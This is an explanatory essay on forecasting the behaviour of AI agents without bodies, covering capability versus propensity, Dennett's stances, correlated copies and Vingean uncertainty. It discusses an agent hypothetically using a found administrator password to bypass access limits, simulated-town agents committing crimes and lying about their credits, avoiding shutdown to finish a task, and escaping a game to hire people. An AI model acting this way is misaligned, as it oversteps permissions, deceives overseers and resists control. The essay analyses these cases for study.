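# Predicting the behaviour of a highly capable AI that has internet access and no body

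## What it means to predict an AI system's behaviour

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by taking a series of actions, choosing each one based on the result of the last. Many agents have no robot body. They send text, run code and make requests over a network, and they affect the physical world only through other machines or through people who read what they write. Companies now give these agents long tasks, often with nobody watching each step, so developers, customers and regulators want to know beforehand what an agent will do. But "predict" can mean several different things, and a forecaster can do one of them well and another badly.

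### The system

The agent's core is a model, usually a large language model, which is a mathematical function with billions of numbers called weights. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model's outputs score better, first at continuing human text and later at tasks that people or programs grade. Programmers don't set the weights by hand. Given some text, the trained model computes a probability for every possible next fragment. Ordinary software then picks a fragment at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this randomness, the same request can lead to different answers.

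A model on its own only produces output. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the software that makes it an agent. The harness runs the model in a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness turns the plan into an action and feeds the result back as new input, and the model plans again. The scaffold supplies the tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a store of notes. The harness may also contain checkpoints where a person has to approve an action. A forecast about an agent therefore has to cover the model, harness and scaffold together, because adding a tool or removing an approval step changes the system being predicted even if the model's weights stay the same.

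Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November 2026 the best agents could finish tasks that take a human about a working week. This is a second-hand account of new measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A week's work contains many separate actions, most of which depend on the results of earlier ones.

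### Capability, propensity and affordance

Suppose an agent works inside a company's file store, and an employee asks it to find the contract with a certain supplier. The search tool returns the file's name and location, but the agent gets an error when it tries to open the file because its account doesn't have permission to read that folder. The agent could report the error and stop, ask the employee for access, or look for another copy in old emails. It could also open the folder with an administrator's password that it came across in a settings file earlier in its search.

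*Capability* is what a system can do when it tries or is made to try. Here it is the ability to recognise the password and write the command that uses it. A tester can check this by building a mock file store and telling the agent to break in. *Propensity* is what a system tends to do when it has several options, here whether the agent uses the password without being told to. An *affordance* is an action that the system's tools, permissions and surroundings make possible. The readable settings file and the command line each create one, and an internet connection creates a vast number. If the administrator deletes the settings file, the agent cannot use the password, regardless of its capability or propensity.

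To predict whether the agent will open the folder, a forecaster needs separate evidence of its capability, affordances and propensity. Tests under instruction give only a rough measure of capability because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a system that succeeds under given conditions may not succeed consistently over repeated trials. The forecaster can learn the agent's affordances from the system's configuration, but only by reading it correctly. An administrator who has forgotten about the settings file will forecast wrongly, however well she knows the model. A forecaster can observe propensity only in what the agent chooses to do, so a test in which the tester orders the break-in provides no evidence of it.

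### Four grades of prediction

Forecasts about the contract can take four forms.

1. *Exact prediction* names the particular action that the system will take.
2. *Rate prediction* states how often a kind of behaviour will occur over many runs.
3. *Exclusion* shows that the system will not take a given action, without saying which one it will take.
4. *Outcome prediction* states where the system's actions will lead, without knowing the actions.

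Predicting how often an agent will do something and predicting what it will do in a particular run are more independent than they look. Suppose the developer runs the task a thousand times in a replica of the company's system, and the agent reports the refusal in 900 runs, finds a copy elsewhere in 85 and uses the password in 15 (the figures are invented). She can forecast about fifteen uses of the password in the next thousand runs in the same replica, and would be very surprised by a hundred. But for the next run alone, she can do little better than guess the most common outcome, that the agent will report the refusal.

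Suppose the administrator now moves the contract to a machine that the agent cannot reach. The developer can be nearly certain that the agent will not open that file. But the rates she measured before the move no longer apply, so she cannot say whether the agent will give up, ask for help or keep looking. Ruling out that action also does not rule out the outcome the administrator wanted to prevent, because the agent may find the full text of the contract in an old email. If there are readable copies throughout the store and the agent is a competent searcher, the developer can be confident that the employee will soon have the text. She still cannot predict from this which copy the agent will find or whether it will use the password on the way.

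An AI with a clean record may still misuse the password in later runs. If the chance of misuse in each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which stays above 5 per cent as long as *p* is below roughly 3/*n*. A thousand runs without misuse are therefore compatible with a rate of nearly three in a thousand, or about three thousand misuses in a million runs.

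Published measurements of agents are mostly rates. METR's best-known measure, defined in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. These estimates can be imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a half-the-time figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because the test suite contained few very long tasks. A rate also depends on the mix of cases measured. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, its agents succeeded in 79 per cent of cases at monitoring training runs but completed only 25 per cent of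 the work on software for running finished models, so an average over the two would mislead about both. All these figures measure capability, because they are based on how often agents succeed, and measuring propensity would require counting what agents choose to do.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give exclusion and exact prediction a mathematical form. They suppose that an agent has an internal model of how its actions affect the world, and that it picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average score as that internal model computes it. An observer who has only the agent's past behaviour cannot tell which internal model it has, since a whole set *M* of candidates fits the record. Take two actions, *d* and *d\**, and let Δ be the expected utility of *d* minus that of *d\** according to one candidate. The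 observer can rule out *d\** if, for some alternative *d*,

min Δ > 0, with the minimum taken over every candidate in *M*.

In words, *d* has to beat *d\** on every internal model that the evidence allows. Bellot and colleagues call an agent "weakly predictable" when the observer can rule out at least one action, and "strongly predictable" when she can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the actions she can rule out are the dangerous ones. But this kind of exclusion assumes that the agent chooses what is best by its own model, so it fails if the agent blunders. Moving the contract to an unreachable machine does not require this assumption.

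### Three strategies for making a prediction

The usual account of how people make such forecasts comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagines a person playing chess against a computer and trying to anticipate its moves. The player can use three strategies, which Dennett calls stances.

A player who takes the *physical stance* predicts the machine's next move from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, and no other stance can predict a breakdown, but a computer has too many variables for the calculation to be feasible. For a neural network, it would mean tracing the electrical state of the chips that run it. In practice, the physical stance yields predictions such as "it will not answer, because the power is off".

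A player who takes the *design stance* ignores the physics and assumes that every part does its job. Someone who has the program can work out the move by following its instructions. This strategy works only partly for a neural network. The developer knows all the arithmetic because she has every weight, and she can run a copy of the model on the same input to get the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences. Dennett remarks that a computer's digital nature cancels out microscopic chance unless someone builds in a randomiser. Language models usually do run with one, the draw described above, so she must reproduce that draw as well to predict one output exactly. For a long task she also needs the later inputs, which include web pages, error messages and replies that do not exist until the agent has acted. Even then, running a copy shows her only what the model does in that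 case and gives her no reason to expect the same in a slightly different one.

She lacks design knowledge at a higher level. Dennett's examples of functional parts in a chess program include "strategy-generators" and "consequence-testers". Someone who knows what such parts are for can predict what the program will do without following each calculation. Training doesn't label parts by function, and the research field called interpretability tries to work out those functions from the weights afterwards. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to view in this way, even though people had written those programs by hand.

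The remaining option is the *intentional stance*, in which the player credits the machine with goals and information, works out the most rational move, and predicts that move. Dennett insists that this involves no claim that the computer really has beliefs or desires. Ascribing them is a method of calculation, and it is worth using if the predictions come true. Similarly, Reid and colleagues explain that when they write that an agent "plans", they mean that its outputs resemble those that people associate with planning.

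The intentional stance works only if the forecaster knows the system's goals, and it does not provide a way to find them. In chess the rules supply the goal, but a neural network's weights are not labelled with its goals. The agent in the file store shows why this matters. Its goal might be to deliver the document, or to deliver it within the limits the company has set. Both goals fit every earlier task in which no file was locked, but a forecaster who assumes the first would expect the agent to use the password, while one who assumes the second would expect it to report the refusal.

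She also has to assume that the system is good at pursuing its goals, and Dennett concedes that design flaws will falsify predictions in ways nobody can foresee from this stance. Language models have such flaws in unexpected places. Reid and colleagues note that they fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks and react to small changes of wording. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, even as the models' performance on checkable tasks kept improving. In the file store, an agent might take neither rational course and instead make up the terms of the contract.

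When a prediction about a person fails, Dennett observes, we first revise our view of what the person knew or wanted, and only later doubt their rationality. If we do the same with an AI system, we can find a goal to fit almost any behaviour after the event. A forecast from the intentional stance is therefore a real test only if the forecaster fixes the goals in advance. When people are too erratic for the intentional stance, Dennett says, others rely on the record of how they have responded. For an AI agent, that means counting how often a behaviour occurs across runs and forecasting its rate.

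### Lovelace, Turing and Wiener on surprise

Doubts that a machine can surprise its makers are older than the electronic computer. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, and denied that it could originate anything new: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." She meant that the procedure had to come from people, not that they would know the answers beforehand. She expected the machine to compute values too laborious for anyone to work out by hand.

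In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing quotes Ada Lovelace and discusses a variant of her claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replies that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect. He thinks philosophers and mathematicians overlook this because they tend to assume that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. He also gives a harder case, a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number.

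Anyone who had the program could have worked out its answers, but an observer who had only past answers could not predict new ones. Turing's learning machine, which a teacher trains by reward and punishment, is nearly the reverse case. He writes that the teacher will be largely ignorant of what goes on inside the machine, yet still able "to some extent" to predict its behaviour. Developers of present models are closer to the teacher's position, except that they can also read every number inside the model.

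In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener draws a warning from programs that play checkers (draughts). These programs score each possible move by factors the programmer has chosen, such as pieces won and freedom of movement. A learning version periodically reviews past games and resets the weight of each factor to match the games that ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer with tactics he might not have foreseen.

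In his 1960 article, Wiener granted that people can perhaps understand any machine they make, sooner or later. But a machine may act faster than its operators can work out what it is doing, in which case they understand it only after the damage is done. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt over unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Arthur Samuel, the engineer behind IBM's checkers program, called Wiener's earlier paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, on the whole, "a level-headed assessment" and named the 1960 article among the later ones that differ from it, but this contrast does not affect Wiener's point about timing.

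## What changes when a system has no body but can use the internet

### What a body tells an observer

Suppose a human clerk, rather than an AI agent, is looking for the supplier's contract. Someone who has never met her can still predict much of her afternoon. She can be in only one room at a time, she needs a minute or two to read a page, and she cannot break down the archive door. Around six she will want to go home. The first three predictions rule out things she could do only without human limits of place, speed and strength. The observer can predict that she will want to go home because he has a body too, and knows from experience roughly what hunger, tiredness and fear of injury make people do.

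Very little of this applies to an agent. Distance hardly limits it, since it can act on any machine that accepts its connection. It can work through the night, and its operator can start fifty copies to search fifty folders at once. As Wiener feared would happen with fast machines, an observer who could have stopped the clerk at the archive door may learn what the agent did only afterwards, from the logs.

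An AI without a body still has limits. A large model runs only on powerful hardware, and somebody pays for every hour of it. The agent needs an account with the right permissions to read the company's files, money to buy anything, and a person's cooperation to finish many jobs. A forecaster can use these limits to rule out actions, but they are less reliable than the limits of the clerk's strength, because the clerk will not become strong enough to break the door in one afternoon. An agent that starts the afternoon with no money and no password may have both by four o'clock, if it can earn money and find the password in a settings file. A forecaster can therefore rule out an action for lack of permission only after ruling out every way the agent could get permission.

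### The argument that software without a body is harmless

A networked agent can affect things outside its own computer in five main ways, and the search for the contract could involve all of them. The agent can send messages, such as an email asking the supplier for a copy. It can write and run code, on the company's machines or on others it can access. It can buy things, such as access to a database of company records. It can hire a person, perhaps a courier who collects the paper original from a warehouse and doesn't know that the client is a program. And it can pass part of the job to other AI systems, such as the supplier's customer-service agent.

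The essay *Memetic Judo #2* covers most of these routes in reply to people who do not fear a misaligned AI as long as it has no body. They argue that a system confined to the internet has very limited means of affecting the physical world, and that it would probably not turn against people while it depends on them to maintain its servers and power supply.

The shortest reply in the essay, credited to Karl von Wendt, is that a human dictator could not invade a country on his own either. This shows that large physical effects don't require a strong body. It does not show that an AI could bring them about, because a dictator already has an army that obeys him, while an AI would have to pay, persuade or deceive each of its helpers. The essay assumes an AI with at least expert skill in programming, law, psychology and most other work that needs no hands, and lists what it could try, but does not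 measure how often these attempts would succeed. They could fail because bank staff check identities, hired people ask questions and administrators close accounts. How much harm such a system could do therefore depends on its capability and on how well these people do their jobs, neither of which can be inferred from its lack of a body.

The point about servers and power is a prediction about what the system would be inclined to do, and it rests on three assumptions. The system must have goals that a shutdown would obstruct, it must understand its own dependence, and the harm must threaten its supply of servers or power. A fraud that empties a pension fund, for example, does not threaten the electricity grid. Depending on people in general is also different from depending on a particular operator, since a system that can rent servers elsewhere no longer needs the company that first ran it.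 But people own and repair the buildings that house all those servers, so they have a way to stop an agent if they know what it is doing and where it is running.

### Simon's ant

A forecaster who can learn little from the agent's body might look at its surroundings instead. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave the classic reason for doing so in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969. He describes an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a small, steep dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Drawn on paper, its track looks irregular and hard to describe, though it has a general direction.

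Simon argues that the ant knows roughly where home lies, cannot see far ahead, and deals with each obstacle when it gets there. The path's complexity comes from the beach. Another small creature with the same home might take a very similar route. A machine of the same size might too, if it followed a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle.

He offered this as a hypothesis to test, first about ants and then about people. He argued that, to the extent that a thinking person adapts well to a task, her behaviour mostly reflects the task and her goals, and reveals only a few limits of her inner machinery. If the same is true of AI agents, a forecaster can predict their behaviour without understanding their weights, but needs to know their goals and have an accurate description of their environment.

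Nobody has a full map of the open internet, where pages change from minute to minute, services go down, and strangers answer emails or ignore them. According to *Lifeworld Analysis*, the environment determines the effects of an agent's actions, so the command "open the first search result" may have different effects on Monday and Tuesday. A tester can save copies of a thousand websites but can't save replies to emails that haven't been sent.

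People and other programs on the internet also react to what the agent does. An administrator who notices failed log-ins blocks the account, and another company's agent changes its offer after reading a message from the first agent. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes complex environments as ones in which actions alter the conditions for later decisions. A small difference early in a task can therefore leave the agent in a different environment by the end.

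Simon qualified his claim about people in two ways. He considered only thinking, leaving out "glands and viscera", and he counted a person's memories as part of the environment to which she adapts. The second qualification is hard to apply to a language model. A forecaster can treat the agent's notes and logs as environment because she can open and read them. But the model also absorbed a vast amount of text in training. If that text counts as environment too, much of the environment is inside the weights, where she cannot simply read it. *Lifeworld Analysis* makes a related criticism, that Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell tended to blur the difference between agent and environment. Weizenbaum (1975), a computer scientist, objected more broadly to Simon's ant analogy, which he saw as an example of scientists deliberately distorting reality and then accepting the distortion as a complete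 account.

The analogy also gets worse as agents become more capable. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2026) treats the intelligence of individual agents as a major source of complexity in its own right. An ant that meets a wall walks along it, but a capable agent might climb over it, pay someone to open a gate, or work out that it doesn't need to reach the other side. A forecaster can't tell from a map of the wall which of these the agent will do.

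### Copies and repeated runs

Software does have one great advantage for a forecaster, which is that she can run it again. If she gives the clerk the same task twice, the clerk remembers the first time. But a developer can reset an agent and its mock file store to exactly the same starting state and run the task a hundred thousand times, with only the random draws differing. If the true rate of some behaviour in that setting is *p*, the rate she measures over *n* independent runs will typically miss it by about

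√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Repeated runs can measure an AI's honesty more precisely than any employer can measure a clerk's. If a system misuses passwords in 1.5 per cent of runs, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.4 percentage points after a thousand runs and 0.04 after a hundred thousand.

The precision applies only to the replica, however. Suppose that misuse depends partly on the wording of an error message, that the wording changes from day to day on the real system, and that all copies of the agent see the same wording on the same day. Because the copies have the same weights, a message that tips one of them towards using the password will tend to tip the others as well. Let ρ be the correlation between any two copies on the same day. The average number of misuses among *n* copies is still *np*, but the variance, which measures how widely the daily count spreads around that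 average, is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

With a thousand independent copies (ρ = 0), the developer can expect about fifteen misuses a day, give or take four. If ρ is 0.1, the average is still fifteen, but the typical spread is almost forty. The developer would then see many days with hardly any misuse and an occasional day with a hundred cases or more. A company with a thousand clerks also has some dishonest ones, but the same error message is unlikely to prompt so many of them to act dishonestly on the same day.

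Correlation also limits what she can learn from testing. From *n* runs on one day, she learns as much about the long-run average as she would from *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent runs. In this invented case, a thousand runs are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and even a million runs that day would not be equivalent to more than ten. She would learn more by testing fewer copies under many different conditions.

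Even then, she may miss a sudden change between two conditions that look alike. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) reports that, in some settings, a small increase in how much a language agent has to keep track of can abruptly break its internal picture of its situation, so a rate measured just below that point is a poor guide to what happens just above it.

### Whether a system without needs has drives

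The clerk's wish to go home came from her body, and some AI researchers and philosophers think all genuine wants do. In the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks turned away from programs that reason about symbols and built robots that sense and act in the real world. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Mind Over Machine* (1986) that a device with human-like intelligence would need a body and a social upbringing roughly like ours.

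Froese and Ziemke (2009) argue in *Enactive artificial intelligence* that a robot body is not enough. They see the problem as how anything can matter to a system from its own point of view, and not just from its designer's. They point out that Brooks himself, about ten years after his first robots of this kind, suspected that researchers had missed some general truth about living systems, since even insects were more robust and flexible than the machines.

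The first requirement they name is *constitutive autonomy*, meaning that the system continually produces and maintains itself, as a living cell does. The second is *adaptivity*, meaning that it regulates its own activity to stay within the conditions under which it can survive. An agent on a rented server does neither, because technicians maintain the hardware and its developers chose what to reward in training. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, discuss a proposal to ground values in self-sustaining patterns of sensing and movement. That proposal also seems to leave out a program that only exchanges text and code.

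Even if an agent without a body has no drives of its own, it may still do things beyond its instructions. Froese and Ziemke, who want to explain natural minds, concede that this limitation "might not be relevant" from an engineering point of view, and a forecaster is in the engineer's position. As with Dennett's chess computer, the forecast depends on whether some goal organises the system's behaviour, wherever the goal came from. An assigned task can even give the system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish the task once it is off.

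If Froese and Ziemke are right, prediction becomes harder in one respect. An animal's needs are among the best clues to what it will do. Even an observer who knows nothing else about an animal can predict that it will look for food if it is starving. An agent's servers use electricity, but an observer can't make a similar prediction about the agent from that.

### Fifteen days in a simulated town

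In 2026 Emergence AI ran an experiment in which agents had an artificial need. The main accounts are the company's first report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and a longer paper by its researchers, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*. The company has a commercial interest in the results because it builds autonomous agents for businesses, as Verdict notes.

The researchers set up five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents, for 15 days. The agents had roles such as engineer or conflict mediator, more than 120 software tools, and live weather and news from the real world. They had to earn energy through their actions, and they died if it ran out or if the others voted to remove them. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, although the tools included ones for punching, stealing and burning down buildings. In four towns all ten agents ran on the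 same model, and the fifth town had a mixture. Emergence AI published these results:

| Model behind the agents | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183, in about four days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

For the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues count 237 violations, not 352.

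These figures come from one run per town, which the researchers chose as representative after running each version "several times", without giving the number. They report that the exact counts varied between runs but the general course of each town stayed the same. They used cheaper models, not each company's best, and make no statistical claims about how the models rank. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) nevertheless calls Claude "the safest" in its headline, and *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026) repeats the counts as findings about the models. The thousands of actions in a town are not independent trials, because one arson changes what everyone does next. The experiment shows that the same rules can lead to very different results with different models, but it gives no usable estimate of how often a town of Grok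 agents would collapse.

The designers wrote a need for energy into the GPT-5-mini town, but it did not make the agents behave like hungry animals. The agents broke almost no rules, but they also did not take the actions that would have kept them alive, and all ten died within a week.

All four single-model towns ended with either ten survivors or none, and the mixed town ended with three. This is consistent with identical copies tending to fail together. But shared weights may not be the whole explanation, because agents in the same town also affect one another. The Grok agents, for example, attacked each other and set fires. Four towns are also too few to establish a pattern.

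The agents' companions also seem to have affected their behaviour. According to Akkil and colleagues, about 4.6 per cent of the Grok agents' actions were violations when they lived only with each other, and 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions, after none in the all-Claude town. Emergence AI's first report describes this as peaceful agents adopting "coercive tactics like intimidation and theft", but three violations are weak evidence for that description. The fall in the Grok rate is much larger, though it also comes from comparing only one run with another. If it holds up, a developer who measures an agent's propensities in isolation cannot assume that they will stay the same among other companies' agents.

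The all-Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases an agent told others that it had run out of credits and would shut down, although the ledger showed that it still had some. This kind of deception is harder to exclude than a crime such as arson. Akkil and colleagues recommend software checks that block an action unless certain conditions hold, whatever the agent's reasoning. Their town already had some, such as a rule that agents could vote only inside the town hall. A designer could exclude arson in the same way, or remove the tool for it. But the agents lied through the ordinary messaging tools, which a designer cannot remove without also stopping the agents from working together.

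Emergence AI's two accounts differ on whether an operator could detect trouble early. Akkil and colleagues found that the towns had visibly diverged within the first week, and they think early warning is a realistic aim. The company's first report describes sudden tipping points and suggests that by the time an operator notices a problem, it may be too late to intervene. The researchers drew both conclusions already knowing how the towns had ended. A proper test would be to record forecasts during the first days of new runs and compare them with the outcomes.

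## Why a stronger system's moves are harder to predict than its results

A forecaster who watched enough simulated towns might learn to tell early which ones would collapse. This practice helps less when the system is more capable than she is, because she cannot anticipate everything it will think of. She may still be able to predict where its actions will lead. Chess is the usual example, since programs are far stronger than people and anyone can check the results.

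### A novice and a chess engine

Stockfish is a chess program that plays better than any human. If a novice could always name its next move, in any position and without help, she could play those moves herself and do as well as Stockfish. She does not play nearly that well, so she cannot always predict its moves. But she can correctly predict that Stockfish would beat her.

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book on AI risk, extends this contrast to AI in general. The smarter a system is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its aim. The novice is unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure of the result, which writers on AI call *Vingean uncertainty*, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

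The argument only rules out perfect prediction. Even a novice can predict Stockfish's move when only one is legal, and will often guess right when it can take a queen for free. Suppose a good amateur predicts 90 per cent of its moves (an invented figure) and her mistakes are independent. The chance that she predicts all forty moves of a game is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 per cent. If she played her own predictions, she would choose a different move from Stockfish about four times a game. A few bad moves are enough to lose, so she can predict most of Stockfish's moves and still lose to it every time.

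The words "without help" matter too, because if she has a copy of Stockfish with the same settings on an equally fast computer, she can run it to see the move. She could then also play as well as Stockfish, but only by using it.

Chess ratings turn her confidence about the winner into a number. In the system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a player whose rating is *D* points above her opponent's has an expected score of

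*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If *D* is 800, then 10^(−2) is 0.01 and *E* is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. With a gap of 200 points it is 0.76, and with no gap it is 0.5. The formula contains nothing about moves. The forecaster only needs the two ratings, which come from the results of past games. But *E* is an average, so a score of 0.99 could mean 98 wins and two draws in a hundred games, or 99 wins and a loss. She still does not know which game will be the exception.

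The novice can be unsure of every move Stockfish will make and still be sure it will win, even though the moves determine the result. Suppose a second program picks its moves at random, using the novice's probabilities for Stockfish. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Stockfish will move its knight, this program moves the knight 30 per cent of the time. Her forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, but she has a much better chance of beating the random one, because its strange moves are probably blunders, while a strange move by Stockfish probably means it has found something she missed.

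A person predicting Stockfish's moves knows that it chooses them for their effect on the result. To use this to guess the moves better, she would have to calculate their consequences, which she can't do. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point about the logic of the game. The rules determine what follows from every move, but nobody can work all of it out, so a person's beliefs about the result can include information that her guesses about each move lack.

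### When the result is predictable outside chess

The novice can predict that Stockfish will beat her because she knows it plays to win, it is much better at chess than she is, and skill decides who wins the game. Outside chess, any of these conditions can be missing.

If a programmer reversed the scores Stockfish gives to positions, it would play to lose, and she would have to predict the opposite result. Whether anyone can know a trained AI agent's goal depends on how training shapes that goal. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, adds that in most real cases people may know the goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". Someone who knew that a very capable system had this goal and would achieve it could still say very little about the resulting world.

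Even a forecaster who knows a system's exact goal can predict only whether the system will achieve it. In chess, only the result matters, not how many pawns the winner gave up. But a company that sends an agent to find a contract also cares whether the agent uses an administrator's password or lies to the supplier along the way. Yampolskiy thinks that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. He gives no count to support "most", but his point matters because much of what people fear from agents is how they might reach their goals.

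Predicting the result also requires a large margin of skill in the relevant field. A lead of 50 Elo points gives an expected score of only 0.57. An agent may write code far better than any employee but be no better than average at persuading a warehouse manager to open a box. It may also face strong opponents, since other companies have agents too. If two copies of Stockfish play each other, the novice can predict neither the moves nor the winner. Skill also can't make up for a bad enough starting position; for example, Stockfish can't win with only its king left, even against the novice.

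Outside chess, people seldom have a good measure of how much better one competitor is than another. Elo ratings work because players meet often and every game has a clear result. Nobody has a rating for getting contracts by email, so a forecaster who says an agent is "far better" at it is usually relying on a few tests or a general impression.

Finally, skill must be able to control the result. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the AI and mathematics website Arbital, points out that even a perfect player of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. In roulette, skill makes no difference. Many natural processes are in between because they are *chaotic*, meaning that small differences in the starting conditions grow very quickly. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office. It contains roughly 10^25 molecules,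 and the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions.

Suppose the error in a forecast of some chaotic process doubles every τ days. If the first measurement is off by *e*, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches *a*, then the forecast lasts for

*T* = τ log₂(*a*/*e*) days.

Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten doublings of the error. If the error doubles every two days, that is another twenty days. Greater intelligence does not change this much, because the missing information is about the world and can't be worked out by thinking. If an agent has to bet on whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year, neither the agent nor its forecaster can do much better than look up how often it rains at that time of year.

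Chaos limits weather prediction more than it limits what an agent can achieve. Suppose an agent has to send an original paper contract across town in eight weeks and keep it dry. It can't pick a dry day that far ahead, but it can tell the courier to use a waterproof case. A capable agent will often look for a plan that works whatever the unpredictable process does. So a forecaster can't conclude that a result is impossible for the agent just because a chaotic process could affect it.

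### Strategies that nobody thought of

A forecaster can't rule out an action or estimate its rate without thinking of it first. A system is *cognitively uncontainable* when people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. Vingean uncertainty is the best-known cause, but Arbital also describes a stronger kind of uncontainability, in which the system relies on facts people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise its strategy as good even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool his house could understand a plan to run cold river water over its surfaces, but he wouldn't see why the air conditioner in a drawing would work, because he wouldn't know the physics behind it.

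Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides about how common such strategies would be. One argument for their being common is that human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods used in the twentieth, even though they were the same species. The opposing argument is that people understand some fields very well, such as chemistry, which gives good reason to believe that even an arbitrarily smart agent cannot turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents.

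These arguments are compatible because they are about different fields. But they suggest that an agent without a body is a difficult case, because it acts mainly through software and people, and nobody understands either as well as chemists understand lead.

Arbital notes that a system less competent than a human can also be unpredictable if it searches among possibilities that people have difficulty exploring. Suppose an agent is worse than the company's clerk at reading documents, judging what matters and asking for help. It opens every file it can reach, in order of size, and finds a scan of the contract among the leftover jobs on a print server. The clerk would never have looked there, and the administrator wouldn't have thought to lock the server if she had prepared by asking what a clever person would try.

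The chess argument doesn't apply to this agent, because it is worse at searching than the person predicting it. If she could predict all its steps and copied them, she would search worse than she does now. She can't rely on the result either, because the agent may well find nothing. A weaker system can therefore be unpredictable in both its moves and its results, and in this respect it is harder to predict than Stockfish. So an unexpected action is not in itself a sign of great intelligence.

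Arbital also warns against relying on a task's simplicity to predict the outcome. A person can hold a perfect noughts-and-crosses program to a draw as long as the program can only place its marks. But the program runs on a real computer, and in the article's far-fetched example it makes some transistors work as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. A forecaster can use the rules of a game to exclude outcomes only if the system can't act outside the game, and an agent that already has an internet connection usually has many ways to do so.

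### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy offers a short proof that the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, are unpredictable. It works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Anyone who can predict its decisions can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
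4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.

The first three statements imply that some person is as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the fourth. Yampolskiy rejects the supposition and keeps the other three.

The second step is not always true. If a person needs a week to work out a decision that the system makes in a second, she can predict it with enough notice but can't make it in time herself. She might also get the prediction from a computer, as the novice did with her copy of Stockfish, and few people would say this makes her as smart as the machine. To exclude these cases, the proof must be limited to people who predict unaided and fast enough to act.

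The third step works only if "the decisions" means all of them. Someone who predicts nine out of ten isn't necessarily as smart as the system, since the tenth may be the one that required its intelligence. So the proof shows only that no one can predict *every* decision, which would be true even if each person made just one mistake in a million decisions.

This still leaves most kinds of prediction possible. Some single decisions are easy to predict. Anyone who can multiply can predict that a superintelligence trying to answer 17 × 23 correctly will answer 391. A developer can still measure how often a system does something, and Yampolskiy says that his result does not rule out statistical predictions that are better than chance. He also accepts that people may be able to predict outcomes. Deep Blue's developers, for example, did not know which moves the chess computer would make, but they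 expected it to try to win. An administrator can also rule out some actions by removing the means to take them.

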